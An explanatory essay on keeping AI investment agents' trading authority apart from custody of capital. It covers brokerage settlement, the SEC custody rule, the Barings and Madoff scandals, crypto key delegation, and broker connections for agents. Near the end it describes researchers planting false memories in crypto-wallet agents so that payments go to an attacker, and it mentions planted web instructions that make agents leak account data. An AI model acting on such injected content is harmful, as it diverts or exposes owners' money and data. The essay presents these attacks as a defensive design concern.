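# Separating trading authority from custody of capital for AI investment agents

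## Who does what when a machine trades someone's money

Trading authority is the right to buy and sell within an investment account, but not to withdraw from it. Custody means holding the assets or having the authority to take them out. Separating the two means giving them to different parties. Investors have long done this when they hire a human portfolio manager. The manager picks the securities, and a bank or broker, called the custodian, keeps them and acts only on authorised instructions.

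The same split works when the manager is software. An AI investment agent is an AI system that chooses trades with someone else's money and sends or drafts the orders. In *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, Zhu and Cai (2026) write that Robinhood, an American retail broker, reported in July 2026 that customers had opened nearly 100,000 accounts for AI agents. The accounts held more than $100 million, or roughly $1,000 each. Zhu and Cai caution that the company's figure is not a count of active or profitable accounts.

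In a larger case, an owner with $10 million moves $1 million into a new account at a broker. An AI agent may trade only in that account and has no access to the accounts holding the other $9 million. The new account is a cash account, so the agent must pay in full for whatever it buys. Only the owner can deposit or withdraw money.

### One order, from decision to settlement

Suppose the agent decides to buy 1,000 shares of a company at about $50 each, which would use five percent of the account. A human manager would ordinarily make this decision under a mandate, the owner's written instructions on what to buy and how much risk to take. Here the agent does the manager's job, and the owner still sets the mandate.

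The order goes first to the broker. *Trade Execution* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains that people who trade online have no direct connection to the market, though they often assume they do. The broker decides whether to send the order to an exchange, a market maker (a firm that stands ready to buy or sell at publicly quoted prices), an electronic network that matches buyers with sellers, or another division of its own firm, which fills the order from inventory. The broker owes its customers "best execution", meaning the best terms reasonably available. No SEC rule sets a deadline for filling an order, and the price can move while the order travels.

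The broker's place in the chain matters more for safety than its choice of market. The agent's order is only a request until the broker passes it on, so a rule such as "no single order above $100,000" can run on the broker's computers, where the agent cannot edit it.

Once the order reaches a market, the market's systems match it with a seller and report the trade to a clearing house. For American shares, this is the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), part of the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), whose *The Lifecycle of a Trade* describes the sequence. The clearing house becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, and it completes the trade if one of them defaults, according to DTCC's *NSCC Market Risk*. It also nets each broker's trades for the day, so a broker whose customers bought 10,000 shares of a company and sold 9,000 has only 1,000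 to collect.

In return for this guarantee, the clearing house takes deposits from its member firms based on their unsettled trades, and it reassesses those deposits every 15 minutes during the day. Neither the agent nor the owner is a member. The broker is responsible for their trades, so it has its own reason to stop a reckless order.

Settlement, the actual swap of shares for cash, follows on Tuesday. Since 28 May 2024, most American securities trades have had to settle in one business day instead of two, under a rule the SEC describes in *New “T+1” Settlement Cycle*. The clearing house sends the net amounts to the Depository Trust Company, which moves the shares electronically from the selling firm's account to the clearing house's and then to the buying firm's. The firms' banks move the money.

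The owner's custodian holds the shares after the trade. In this example the broker is also the custodian, as it is for most small investors. A large institution may prefer a separate bank, which holds the assets and settles the trades the manager makes through one or more brokers.

On Tuesday evening the account holds $950,000 in cash and $50,000 in shares. The agent caused shares to replace some of the cash in an account that belongs to someone else, but it never held either. This protects the owner against theft by withdrawal, but it doesn't guarantee a fair price. If the agent had paid $60 for shares worth $50, $10,000 of the owner's money would have gone to the seller, and the broker, the clearing house and the custodian would all have processed the trade as usual.

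### Orders, short sales and borrowed money

The agent can place several types of order. A market order buys or sells immediately at whatever price is available, so it secures the trade but not the price. A limit order sets the worst acceptable price. For example, one to buy at $50 will execute at $50 or less, or not at all. The SEC's *Types of Orders* also describes the stop order, which becomes a market order once the share reaches a chosen price. Investors often use stop orders to cap a loss.

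Short sellers profit when a share's price falls. They borrow a share, sell it, and later buy one back to return to the lender. In an example from the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on short sales, an investor who borrows a share and sells it at $60 makes $20 if the price drops to $40 and loses $20 if it rises to $80. The possible loss has no limit, since the price can in theory keep rising.

Margin is money the broker lends against the contents of the account, and leverage is the general term for holding positions larger than the money behind them. American rules let an investor borrow up to half the purchase price of securities, and afterwards the investor's own stake must stay at or above 25 percent of their value. Many brokers require 30 to 40 percent, according to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on margin accounts.

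These rules determine whether the owner can lose more than the $1 million. With a margin account, the agent could borrow another $1 million and buy $2 million of shares. If the shares fell by a third, the owner's stake would drop to the 25 percent minimum, below which the broker may sell the shares without asking anyone. If the price fell by 70 percent before the broker could sell, the shares would fetch $600,000 against a debt of $1 million. The owner would owe $400,000 plus interest, which would have to come out of the other $9 million. In a cash account without short selling, the owner can lose at most $1 million. The SEC warns that some brokers' application forms make margin the default, so an owner who wants this limit has to check which type of account the form opens.

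A further problem is that an agent trading many times an hour can take on and shed a large position between two checks. On 4 June 2026 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, replaced its day-trading rules, including a $25,000 minimum for frequent day traders, with a test of whether a margin account holds enough equity for its trading during the day. Brokers have until 20 October 2027 to adopt the new test. FINRA (2026) permits brokers to block a trade that would create a shortfall, but it also accepts a single calculation per day, so whether a fast agent is stopped before it makes such a trade depends on the broker.

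### Rules, drafts and agents

Computers have traded for decades, but most of them were not AI agents. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) divides this history into three generations. The first automated rules, such as those for splitting a large order into small ones. The second automated predictions, and people decided how to use them. The third, now emerging, automates much of the workflow, from reading the news to placing the trade.

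What matters for authority is who makes the final move, and on that basis there are three arrangements to keep apart.

A fixed-rule algorithm sends orders itself, but only those its programmers' instructions produce. It can do great damage if the instructions are wrong, but it cannot read a press release and come up with a new plan.

An AI that drafts orders may do all the analysis and fill in every field of the order, which a person then approves or rejects. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, call this a co-pilot system. The protection it gives depends on how carefully the person checks each draft, and someone who approves fifty in a morning may not be checking them closely.

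An AI agent that sends its own orders needs no approval for each trade. FINRA's *GenAI* defines AI agents as systems that can plan, decide and act for a user "without predefined rules or logic programming", and lists as one risk that they may exceed the authority the user meant to give them. Mao and colleagues grade such systems by autonomy. At their "delegated" level, the agent carries out a broad range of transactions within set policies while people periodically review its work. This fairly describes the agent with the $1 million.

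European law counts trading as algorithmic when a computer automatically determines features of an order such as its timing, price or quantity, "with limited or no human intervention", in the definition that the EU's markets regulator quotes in ESMA (2022). According to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the law firm CMS's summary of a briefing the regulator issued in February 2026, trading can be algorithmic even if a person steps in before the order goes out, because the algorithm may already have set the terms. An AI that only drafts orders can therefore fall into the same legal class as one that sends them. This is reasonable, since a bad price is equally bad whoever sends the order, but someone who wants to know how much an AI can do alone still needs to know who sends it.

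Gong's model separates the agent's proposed decision, D, from the action that reaches the market, q = Λ(D; A, S). A is how far the agent may act without approval, S is how well people can supervise it, and Λ represents the approvals, limits and checks between the proposal and the action. Two agents with identical proposals can therefore affect the market very differently. Gong expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with AI systems working as supervised co-pilots, monitors and constrained executors of trades.

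Zhu and Cai similarly separate access to tools, delegated authority and investment skill. Giving an agent the ability to place orders immediately exposes the owner to losses without making the agent any better at investing. In their review of research up to August 2026, Zhu and Cai found no general AI method publicly shown to earn lasting excess returns after costs, though private firms may have better results that they don't publish.

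### Does useful work require power?

One proposal in AI safety is to design AI systems with a penalty for gaining power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The worry is that a very powerful system could do great harm if its goals were wrong, and that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more power.

Some people object that this would make AI useless, because valuable work takes resources and authority. A system that runs a business, for example, needs a budget, staff and the right to sign contracts. If resources and authority are power, they argue, then penalizing power means penalizing the work itself, and a system that took the penalty seriously would do very little.

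This objection is hard to resist in portfolio management because the work produces money. Unlike a translation, which is useful to people who want to read that text, money is useful for almost anything, so a system that produces it for itself gains power. If the agent turned $1 million into $2 million and could spend the proceeds, succeeding at the task would itself increase its power.

Human fund managers can trade money without controlling the proceeds, so the objection is wrong to assume that the two must go together. A manager may double a client's pension without being able to spend any of it. But someone who directs $1 million in the market has some power even without withdrawal rights. They can lose the money, and perhaps move the price of a thinly traded share. How much power an agent has depends on which parts of the authority it holds.

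When a machine trades someone's money, there are four jobs to assign: choosing trades, sending the orders, moving assets out of the account, and setting the limits and the amount of capital the agent trades. The table shows who does each job under the three arrangements, and under a fourth that Mao and colleagues describe, in which an AI agent controls the keys to its own digital wallet.

| Power | Fixed-rule algorithm | AI that drafts orders | AI agent in the $1 million account | AI agent with its own wallet |
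|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing trades | The people who wrote the rules | AI proposes, a person decides | Agent | Agent |
| Sending orders | Algorithm | A person | Agent | Agent |
| Moving assets out | Owner | Owner | Owner | Agent |
| Setting limits and capital | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner, if the wallet enforces any limits |

The agent in the example has the first two powers and needs no others to buy and sell shares. The agent that holds the wallet also has the third, so any error or hijacking that reaches its keys can empty the account.

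The fourth power, the right to call for more capital, is easier to overlook. An agent that has this right but cannot withdraw money could draw another $4 million from the owner's other accounts and have half the fortune under its direction. It could also reach that share with the owner's consent, since good results are a reason to give a manager more money. An owner who adds capital after every profitable quarter has let the agent's trading record determine how much it manages.

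## Deciding who can move the assets out

Over more than sixty years, American regulators have defined when someone who manages an investment account also has the power to take the money. The definition is in Rule 206(4)-2 under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, usually called the custody rule. The rule applies to investment advisers registered with the SEC, which are firms that clients pay to manage or advise on their investments. Such a firm would have to follow it when running an AI agent for clients. An owner who connects their own software to their own account would not, but they can still use the definition to check whether the agent could empty the account.

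The first version, from 1962, equated custody with physical possession, since shares were then paper certificates. SEC (2003) widened the definition to cover any adviser that holds client assets, directly or indirectly, or has "any authority to obtain possession of them". An adviser therefore has custody if it holds a client's share certificate, even for an afternoon. It also has custody if it has permission to withdraw from the client's account, for instance through a power of attorney to sign cheques, or a legal position that gives it access to the assets, such as trustee of a trust or general partner of an investment partnership.

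An adviser that may deduct its own fees from a client's account also has custody. Several firms asked the SEC to leave fee deduction out of the definition. It refused, because clients need account statements to check that the adviser hasn't taken more than it was owed. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that pays for its data feeds or computing time out of the $1 million. Each payment may be small and legitimate, but the agent needs the ability to send the owner's money to outsiders. The owner can avoid this by paying those bills from another account.

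Advisers with custody of client assets must generally keep them at a "qualified custodian", such as a bank or a registered broker. The custodian normally sends statements directly to the client at least every quarter, so that the client can spot withdrawals they never authorised. Someone who uses an AI agent should likewise get the account balance from the broker, and treat the agent's own summary as a convenience.

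### Why delivery versus payment blocks a withdrawal

Every manager moves money in some sense, because buying shares sends cash out of the account. If that counted as authority to obtain possession, all managers would have custody, and the term could not be used to tell them apart.

In a footnote to its 2003 rule, the SEC wrote that an adviser's authority to tell a broker or custodian "to effect or to settle trades" is not custody. This is because custodians generally have instructions to release cash from an account only when the corresponding securities come in, and to release securities only when the cash comes in, an arrangement called delivery versus payment.

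Suppose a thief hijacks the agent that trades the $1 million account and tries to steal $50,000 by requesting a transfer to an outside bank account. The custodian refuses because no securities are coming in to match the payment.

The thief might then invent a trade by posing as the seller of 1,000 shares at $50 and having the agent agree to buy them. The custodian now has a valid instruction to pay $50,000, but only when it receives the shares. If they never arrive, the custodian doesn't pay. If they do arrive, the thief has swapped $50,000 of shares for $50,000 of cash and gained nothing.

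For the same reason, the agent can't give away shares the account already owns. The custodian releases them only when the buyer's cash arrives, and that cash goes into the account, where the agent can't withdraw it either.

The agent can therefore change what the account holds, but each trade must bring in what was agreed in return. A thief could still profit by selling the agent overpriced shares, but the account would lose money through a trade rather than a withdrawal.

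The protection also depends on the custodian having such instructions, which custodians "generally" do, according to the SEC's footnote. In the $1 million account, the broker is the custodian and handles settlement itself, so the agent sends only orders. An institution that keeps its assets at a separate bank may let its manager send settlement instructions directly to the bank. The institution then has to find out whether the bank would also accept an instruction to deliver shares for nothing in return.

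Some assets do not settle by delivery versus payment (DVP), so they can leave an account without anything having to come in at the same time. The SEC staff's *Engaging on Non-DVP Custodial Practices and Digital Assets* (2019) says these assets carry a "heightened risk" of theft by the adviser, because the custodian is a less effective independent safeguard.

A client might have a $200,000 stake in a private fund that isn't traded on an exchange. A firm called a transfer agent keeps the register of the fund's investors. An adviser with authority over the investment can tell the transfer agent to cash in the stake. The adviser can also choose which bank account receives the money, and might choose their own. The client's custodian isn't involved, so the withdrawal may never appear on the custodian's statements.

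An accountant might catch the theft in a surprise examination, an unannounced yearly check that the client's assets exist. But the SEC's *Safeguarding Advisory Client Assets* (2023), which describes this kind of theft, points out that the accountant may arrive after the money has gone or check a sample of holdings that leaves out the stolen one.

Loans, derivatives, interests in private funds and some foreign securities often settle without delivery versus payment, according to the Investment Adviser Association's *Joint Letter on the February 2017 SEC Guidance on Inadvertent Custody* (2018). An owner can keep these assets out of the agent's account, but this rules out some investment work.

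### What the custodian would honour

Two contracts usually govern a managed account. In one, the client tells the manager what it may do. In the other, the client tells the custodian whose instructions to obey. The manager is often not a party to the second contract and may never have read it.

A client's agreement with the manager may forbid withdrawals while the agreement with the custodian lets the manager make them. In February 2017 the SEC's staff concluded that the manager in this situation has custody "notwithstanding a provision in the advisory agreement to the contrary", as quoted in Winston & Strawn's *Custody Rule Traps for the Unwary* (2019). The staff called this "inadvertent custody".

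The Investment Adviser Association and its co-signatories objected that nobody is "authorized" to do something their own contract forbids, citing Merriam-Webster's definition. They said about 30 percent of advisers had custody and warned that the new reading could extend custody to nearly all advisers who manage institutional accounts. They also warned that thousands of contracts would need amending and many more client accounts would need costly surprise examinations.

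The associations had a reasonable case about who should carry these legal duties. A firm that has promised not to withdraw money, and doesn't know that it could, is hardly in the same position as one that holds the client's chequebook. But the staff were right that the money can be stolen. A custodian checks each instruction against its own agreement and its own list of authorised people. If a dishonest employee or a hacker sends a valid instruction in the manager's name, the money leaves the account, and the client is left with a good legal claim against the manager.

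The same applies to an AI agent's instructions. Developers usually give an agent a system prompt, a text that the model reads before it starts work, and an owner might ask them to include the sentence "Never withdraw money from the account." This instruction is like the manager's promise but weaker, because an owner can sue a manager who breaks a contract. The broker never sees the prompt, so if the agent's login permits withdrawals, the broker will carry out a withdrawal request even if the agent misunderstood its task or believed a fraudulent email, or if a thief sent the request using a stolen login.

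A limit written only in the agent's instructions makes a withdrawal less likely but still possible. To make it impossible, the owner needs to have the custodian enforce the limit.

The SEC's staff suggested that a human manager could restrict its own authority to delivery versus payment by writing to the custodian, with the client and the custodian both agreeing in writing. Without both consents, the manager would keep its original authority, as the law firm Chapman noted in its summary of the guidance.

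The associations reported that custodians for large institutions couldn't apply such letters, because the automated systems that processed transfers did not distinguish between types of settlement. Tracking finer limits on each manager would have required rebuilding those systems. Some custodians did offer more detailed controls on individuals' accounts.

In June 2018 the staff gave partial relief. They would not pursue a manager that had no copy of the custodial agreement, had no reason to know that it allowed withdrawals, and had not recommended or required that custodian. This spared managers a lot of paperwork but did not change which payments a custodian would make.

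An owner setting up an AI agent should therefore ask the custodian which instructions its software would reject if they came from the agent's login. A signed letter restricting the agent is of little use if the software can't enforce it. The owner can test the answer by using that login to request a one-dollar withdrawal.

The legal test leaves one gap in the running example. According to Winston & Strawn, the SEC's staff accept that a manager doesn't have custody merely because it can move assets between a client's own accounts, provided the client has authorised this in writing and the custodians have a copy. This makes sense as protection against theft, since the client still owns everything. But an agent with that permission could move the other $9 million into the account it trades without legally having custody. The owner therefore needs to refuse it permission to move money in as well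 as out.

### Barings and Madoff

Two of the best-known financial scandals of the past forty years happened in firms where one party did jobs that should have been separate, though the firms went wrong in different ways.

In the early 1990s, Nick Leeson ran the Singapore futures business of Barings, a British merchant bank. He managed both the traders and the back office, the staff who record trades, settle them and check the firm's books against the exchange's. When trades lost money, he put them in an account numbered 88888 and kept it out of the reports that London relied on. Because his own staff did the checking, nobody independent of him compared the trades he reported with the trades he had made. London kept sending cash to Singapore to meet the exchange's demands for deposits. In the summer of 1994, the bank's own auditors warned about Leeson's control of both trading and the back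 office. The bank collapsed in February 1995 with losses of £827 million. The official inquiry by Britain's Board of Banking Supervision, published that July, treated his control of both as a central failure.

Leeson lost the bank's money in the market, so a bar on withdrawals would not have stopped him. An independent back office could have discovered the hidden account while the losses were still small. The same danger arises if the AI agent that places the trades also reconciles the account and writes the owner's monthly report. If the agent misinterprets its positions, it will repeat the error in the report, even without any intent to deceive.

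Many advisers already guard against this. The Investment Adviser Association's letter lists controls including having different staff check transfers between the custodian and trading partners, and not letting anyone who makes investment decisions instruct the custodian.

Bernard Madoff's fraud concerned custody more directly, because he managed clients' money and his own brokerage firm held it. The same firm sent clients statements showing trades that had never taken place. Madoff was running a Ponzi scheme: when some clients asked for their money back, he paid them with other clients' deposits. The scheme lasted until December 2008, when too many clients asked at once, and he pleaded guilty to eleven felonies the following year.

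An independent custodian would have made this very difficult. John Coffee, a law professor, explained to the US Senate in 2009 that a custodian accepts a manager's orders to buy and sell but does not send the manager the proceeds. The manager therefore can't use a new investor's deposit to pay an earlier investor. A separate custodian would also have sent its own statements, which would have shown that the shares did not exist.

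The 2003 custody rule had allowed advisers that were also brokers or banks to hold their own clients' assets and send out the statements. In filings from May 2002, the SEC counted 647 advisers that were brokers and 77 that were banks. The rule did not require a surprise examination as long as a qualified custodian sent the statements, even if that custodian was the adviser.

After the Madoff fraud, the SEC required advisers to undergo surprise examinations by an independent accountant in more cases. An adviser or a related firm may still act as custodian of client assets, but the adviser must then also obtain an independent accountant's report on the custodian's controls. A company that supplies an AI agent and also holds the account in which the agent trades would likewise combine management and custody. Restricting the agent's login would not protect the account's owner from the company.

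### Should trading itself count as custody?

In 2023 the SEC proposed replacing the custody rule with a broader one. An adviser would have had custody whenever it had discretionary authority, meaning the authority to decide which assets to buy and sell for a client. The SEC reasoned that an adviser has custody if it can transfer ownership of a client's assets to someone else, as it does when it sells them.

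The SEC made the proposal because it believed its 2003 footnote no longer described much of the industry's trading. It still thought the risk was limited when a custodian exchanged one asset for another. But advisers increasingly dealt in assets that never passed through a custodian, such as the private fund stake whose proceeds could end up in the adviser's own account. The proposal would also have extended the rule from "funds and securities" to almost everything in a client's account, including crypto assets, property and works of art.

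An adviser whose sole power was to instruct a qualified custodian to make trades that settle by delivery versus payment would still have counted as having custody, but the client's assets would have been exempt from the surprise examination. A firm running the agent in the $1 million account would have qualified for this exemption.

The law firm Bressler's *Custody rule or perhaps the safeguarding rule is back* describes a "roar of opposition" from the industry, much of it from people who shared the SEC's aims but thought the proposal far too broad. Dorsey, another law firm, noted that under the proposal advisers might have had custody even when they could not transfer assets to a third party. In March 2025 the SEC's acting chair, Mark Uyeda, said there might be "significant challenges" to going ahead and asked staff to look for alternatives, according to Blockhead's *SEC acting chair signals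 potential rollback of proposed crypto custody rule* (2025).

The agency withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with thirteen others. Any replacement needed a new proposal and a new round of public comment, as Proskauer's *SEC withdraws fourteen rule proposals* explains.

The replacement, proposed in October 2026, takes the opposite approach. *SEC seeks to ease advisors' custody burdens with discretionary trading* (Shaw, 2026) reports that it is meant to let advisers trade at their own discretion without triggering the heavier custody requirements. The public can comment on the proposal until 7 December 2026 (PolicyRisk, *Investment Advisers Get Rule Extension for Secure Client Funds*).

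The 2023 definition is too broad for judging an AI agent, because it would put an agent that can only swap cash for listed shares in the same category as one that can wire the cash to a stranger. That is the distinction an owner most needs to make. But the SEC was right that calling authority "trading" doesn't make an account safe. An agent that may "trade" private fund stakes and choose where the proceeds go can take the money out. The owner has to check whether the agent could move each asset out of the account without an agreed payment coming in.

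### Crypto wallets, where one key does everything

Crypto assets such as bitcoin have no custodian unless the owner chooses one. A blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers, lists which address holds which assets. To move assets from an address, someone has to sign a message with that address's private key, a long secret number. A crypto wallet is the software or device that stores the key.

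The computers that maintain the blockchain check only whether a payment's signature is valid, not who used the key or whether the payment is a purchase or a theft. In an ordinary wallet, the key that lets an agent buy a token also lets it send the whole balance to a stranger, so giving the agent authority to trade also gives it custody.

Anyone with access to the key can transfer the assets, and once the key has been copied, nobody can be sure of having exclusive control, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *SEC clarifies broker-dealer custody rules for crypto assets*. An AI agent that signs its own transactions needs the key, or a program that will sign for it, on a computer it can reach. Anyone who runs or breaks into that computer may be able to copy the key.

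Banks and brokers have procedures for reversing erroneous or fraudulent transfers of ordinary securities, but the SEC noted in its 2023 proposal that a blockchain's design often makes reversal difficult or impossible. The agency also warns, in an investor bulletin quoted by Jenkins (2025), that people who hold their own keys may permanently lose access to their assets if a wallet is lost or hacked.

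Engineers have found several ways to divide the powers again.

The simplest option is to bring back a custodian. Large crypto exchanges such as Binance and Kraken hold customers' coins in wallets that the exchange controls. A customer who wants software to trade creates an API key, a credential that lets a program use the account. The customer can allow the key to read balances and place orders but not to withdraw funds. An agent with that key has much the same powers as one trading through a stockbroker.

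Disabling withdrawals on the agent's key works only if the agent can't change the account's settings. An agent that operates a browser in which the owner is logged in to the exchange might be able to create a second key that allows withdrawals. The agent also must not have access to the account password, the email address that receives confirmations or the device that generates security codes.

The owner also has to trust the exchange. FTX, one of the largest, collapsed in November 2022 after passing billions of dollars of customers' money to a trading firm that its founder also owned. Disabling withdrawals on an agent's key would not have helped those customers.

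Hyperliquid, an exchange that runs on its own blockchain, lets an account owner delegate trading without delegating withdrawals. The owner's main key controls the account. The owner uses it to sign a message approving a second key, which Hyperliquid's documentation calls an API wallet or agent wallet. The second key can sign orders for the main account but can't withdraw from it. "Agent" here means any delegate, including a simple program with no AI. If an AI agent holds only the second key, a thief who steals that key can make bad trades but can't withdraw anything without the main key. The owner can keep the main key on a device the agent can't access, and can use it to replace the agent's key.

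A more flexible method uses a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The assets sit at the program's address, and the program checks every request against rules the owner has set. Suppose the owner puts $1 million of dollar-backed tokens there. The rules might allow the agent's key only to swap between those tokens and ether, on a named exchange, for up to $100,000 at a time. If the agent tries to send tokens to a stranger, the program rejects the request because the rules don't allow plain transfers.

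The swap itself can provide a form of delivery versus payment. Both halves happen in a single transaction, so if the ether doesn't arrive, the payment doesn't happen.

The protection then depends on how precisely the owner writes the list. Many exchange programs let whoever requests a swap choose the address that receives the proceeds. If a rule permits the swap but doesn't fix that address, the agent can effectively withdraw the owner's money through a trade, by using it to buy ether and having the ether delivered to someone else.

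Token approvals can also give others a way to move assets out. On Ethereum and similar blockchains, an exchange program usually needs the owner's standing permission to collect tokens from the account. If the agent can grant this permission to any address, it can grant it to a thief, who can collect the tokens later without another signature from the agent. The owner has to restrict approvals to a list of named programs and keep the right to edit it.

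An owner can also require more than one party to sign. The *Custody Rule Modernization Model Framework* (2025), published on the SEC's website, describes two techniques for advisers that hold crypto without a qualified custodian. With multi-signature, a transfer needs signatures from several separate keys. With multi-party computation, several parties each hold a piece of the signing power and produce a signature jointly. Either way, no single party has control. An agent could hold one of three keys and propose transfers that two people would have to approve. This suits occasional large payments but would be too slow for an agent that trades every few minutes. An owner might therefore combine it with a permission list that lets the agent make routine swaps alone and requires people to sign everything else.

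The SEC's October 2026 proposal would allow some advisers to hold clients' crypto themselves. According to HedgeCo's *SEC Proposed a Crypto Custody Framework for Investment Advisers and Regulated Funds* (2026), the agency said suitable custodians may not be available until many months after a new asset is created. Commissioner Hester Peirce explained that "self-custody" here means the adviser acts as custodian of the client's assets. That would put trading and custody back in one firm, in limited circumstances. If the firm used an AI agent, its clients would depend on how the firm divided the keys.

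### When the agent can sign a transfer

An AI agent called Lobstar Wilde had its own crypto wallet and posted on the social network X. In February 2026 it tried to send a small tip to a user who had asked it for money, but instead sent tokens worth about $250,000.

The $250,000 figure values the tokens at their market price at the time. They belonged to a small, thinly traded cryptocurrency linked to the agent, and selling so many at once would have driven the price down, so the recipient could not have sold them for $250,000. The agent had still given away far more than it intended and could not take the tokens back.

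The agent chose the right recipient but the wrong amount. A cap of $500 per transfer, enforced outside the agent, would have caught the error, but a list of approved addresses would not have if the user had been on it. An agent that only trades doesn't need such a cap, because it has no reason to give assets away.

Attackers can also cause a transfer. In *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025), Patlan and colleagues tested agents built with ElizaOS, open-source software for creating AI agents that can control crypto wallets. Such an agent stores records of past conversations and rereads them when handling a new request. The researchers planted fake records of earlier instructions about where to send payments. When a legitimate user later asked for a transfer, the agent sent the funds to the attacker's address.

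The attacker didn't need the private key and didn't have to be present when the money moved. An agent may use one memory across several platforms, so a message planted on one could redirect a payment that someone else requested on another. In wider tests, false memories were more effective than malicious instructions placed in the request itself. Warnings in the agent's prompt gave little protection, while additional training of the model helped more.

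These agents acted on what they took to be their users' wishes, and their signatures were valid, so the blockchain accepted the transfers. Better memory checks and training can make such errors rarer, and an owner whose agent has to make payments will need both. If the agent's key can't make transfers, the same false memory can't redirect a payment. Even with withdrawals switched off, though, it could lead the agent to buy a worthless token from the attacker.

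## Connecting an AI agent to a brokerage account

An AI model such as Claude or ChatGPT produces text, so it can reach a brokerage account only through another program that turns the text into requests the broker's computers will accept. Account owners used to have to write or find such a program themselves, but in 2026 several American brokers began to supply one.

*Best Brokers for Agentic Trading* (Inskip, 2026) reports that, by 2 November, seven of the 14 brokers reviewed by the comparison site StockBrokers.com ran their own connection for AI agents. The site earns money from brokers, which is a reason for caution about its rankings, but Inskip opened funded accounts and tried the connections. All seven brokers changed their products between the end of July and the start of November, so an owner should check the current terms before relying on any of them.

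### From login to order

The connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic developed for linking AI applications to outside software. A program called an MCP server gives the agent a list of tools, each for one job, such as fetching a balance, looking up a price or placing an order. Any model can call these tools if its application supports MCP.

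The owner usually connects an agent by adding the broker's web address to the AI application, which opens the broker's login page. The owner logs in there and approves the connection. The AI company never receives the password, as Interactive Brokers' *AI Hub* explains, and the agent can call only the tools the broker lists.

When the agent with the $1 million decides to buy 1,000 shares, it calls the order tool with the company, the quantity and the price. The server passes the request to the broker's order system, and the order takes the same route to the market as any other.

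If no tool on the list withdraws money, the agent can't request a withdrawal through this connection. Charles Schwab, which began a limited trial in October 2026, bars the connected model from moving client funds, according to EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026).

But the protocol itself doesn't rule out withdrawals. The crypto exchange Kraken has an MCP server that can offer withdrawal and transfer tools, which it marks as dangerous. Inskip found no way to withdraw through the seven brokers' trading connections, but noted that one of them, Public, lists money transfers among the actions available to its separate agent product. Robinhood introduced a virtual credit card for agents on the same day as its trading connection (Robinhood, 2026). The owner sets the card's spending limit, but an agent with both connections can pay strangers as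 well as trade.

### Which accounts the agent can trade in and read

An owner can let the agent trade in their existing account or open a separate one for it. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a Robinhood customer's agent can place trades only in a dedicated "Agentic" account, which the customer opens while connecting the agent.

If the agent misreads an instruction and sells everything it can, a separate account limits the sale to $1 million of investments instead of $10 million. Most of Robinhood's customers appear to risk far less. According to Zhu and Cai's figures, the customers' agent accounts held roughly $1,000 on average in July 2026, two months after the launch, so at most about one in ten could have held more than $10,000.

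The case for using the main account is that the investments are already in it. Suppose the owner has $3 million of stock in a single technology company and wants help selling it gradually. An agent that can trade only in a separate account can't sell those shares. The owner could let the agent draft orders for the main account but send orders itself only in the separate one.

Other brokers do not require a dedicated account for the agent. In early November, Moomoo had no such account and let agents trade in the main one, while Public offered an optional dedicated account, according to Inskip. Public did not say whether a customer could restrict the agent to that account.

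Permission to read is separate from permission to trade. Robinhood's agents trade in one account but can read all the customer's Robinhood accounts, including account numbers, balances, positions and order history. An owner who kept the whole $10 million at Robinhood would show all of it to the agent and to the company that runs the model. Robinhood says that company's terms govern the data once the company receives it.

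Wide read access makes the agent better at its job. An agent that sees only the $1 million it manages might buy more of the technology company that already makes up nearly a third of the owner's wealth. It could also make the owner lose a tax deduction, because American tax law generally disallows the deduction for a loss on a stock if the investor buys the same stock within 30 days before or after the sale, even in another account. The agent can't avoid this if it doesn't know about the sale.

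An investment agent could leak account information, and limits on its trading don't prevent this. The agent reads news and websites, where someone could plant instructions to reveal what it knows. A thief with account numbers and balances could impersonate the owner convincingly. FINRA has also warned that agents could leak sensitive data by accident, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*.

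Interactive Brokers appears to give narrower access. Inskip reports that each authorisation covers a single account, but Interactive Brokers' *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* lists "linked accounts" among the information available to the AI. An owner with several accounts there should connect the agent and ask it what it can see. A simpler protection is to keep the other $9 million at a different broker and tell the agent only what it needs to know, for example that it shouldn't buy any more technology shares.

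### Drafting orders or sending them

Interactive Brokers started with an agent that could draft orders but not submit them, in a system launched on 1 June (Interactive Brokers, 2026). The agent's proposals appear under a tab called "AI Instructions" on the broker's platform. The client opens a proposal, edits it if necessary and submits it as an order. If a malicious web page causes the agent to propose buying a worthless share, the client can delete the draft.

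The client still has to notice that something is wrong. Inskip tried the system with USO, a fund that tracks the price of oil. When the fund was at $127.66, she told Claude that she expected it to reach $140 within two weeks and asked for an options trade that would profit from the rise. Claude proposed buying the right to buy the fund at $130 and selling someone else the right to buy it at $140. The combined position would be worth up to $10 a share when the options expired.

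Claude chose options that expired on 21 August over ones that expired on 14 August and cost almost the same. It had one good reason, which was that investors held far more of the later contracts, so they should be easier to trade. It also reasoned that the owner would get an extra week for the same money, which Inskip considered a mistake. She calculated that if the fund reached $140 on 13 August, the position expiring the next day would be worth about $8.30 a share and the later one about $6.30, because the option the owner had sold would still have a week to run and would cost more to buy back.

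The order form would not have shown this error, because it contained exactly what Claude meant to propose. Someone checking the form might catch a wrong quantity or an unfamiliar company, but they would have to go through the analysis to catch bad reasoning. People often use an AI because they can't do that analysis or don't have the time.

On 21 October, Interactive Brokers (2026) announced Autonomous Trading, which lets an agent send orders without approval for each one. The client moves cash into an "AI Partition", a separate part of their account, and the agent can trade only there. Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio* sets out the restrictions. The agent can trade shares and options on shares, but can't borrow, sell short or buy penny stocks. The client can't transfer existing investments into the partition. Only individuals with non-margin accounts qualify, which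 excludes companies, retirement accounts and adviser-managed accounts.

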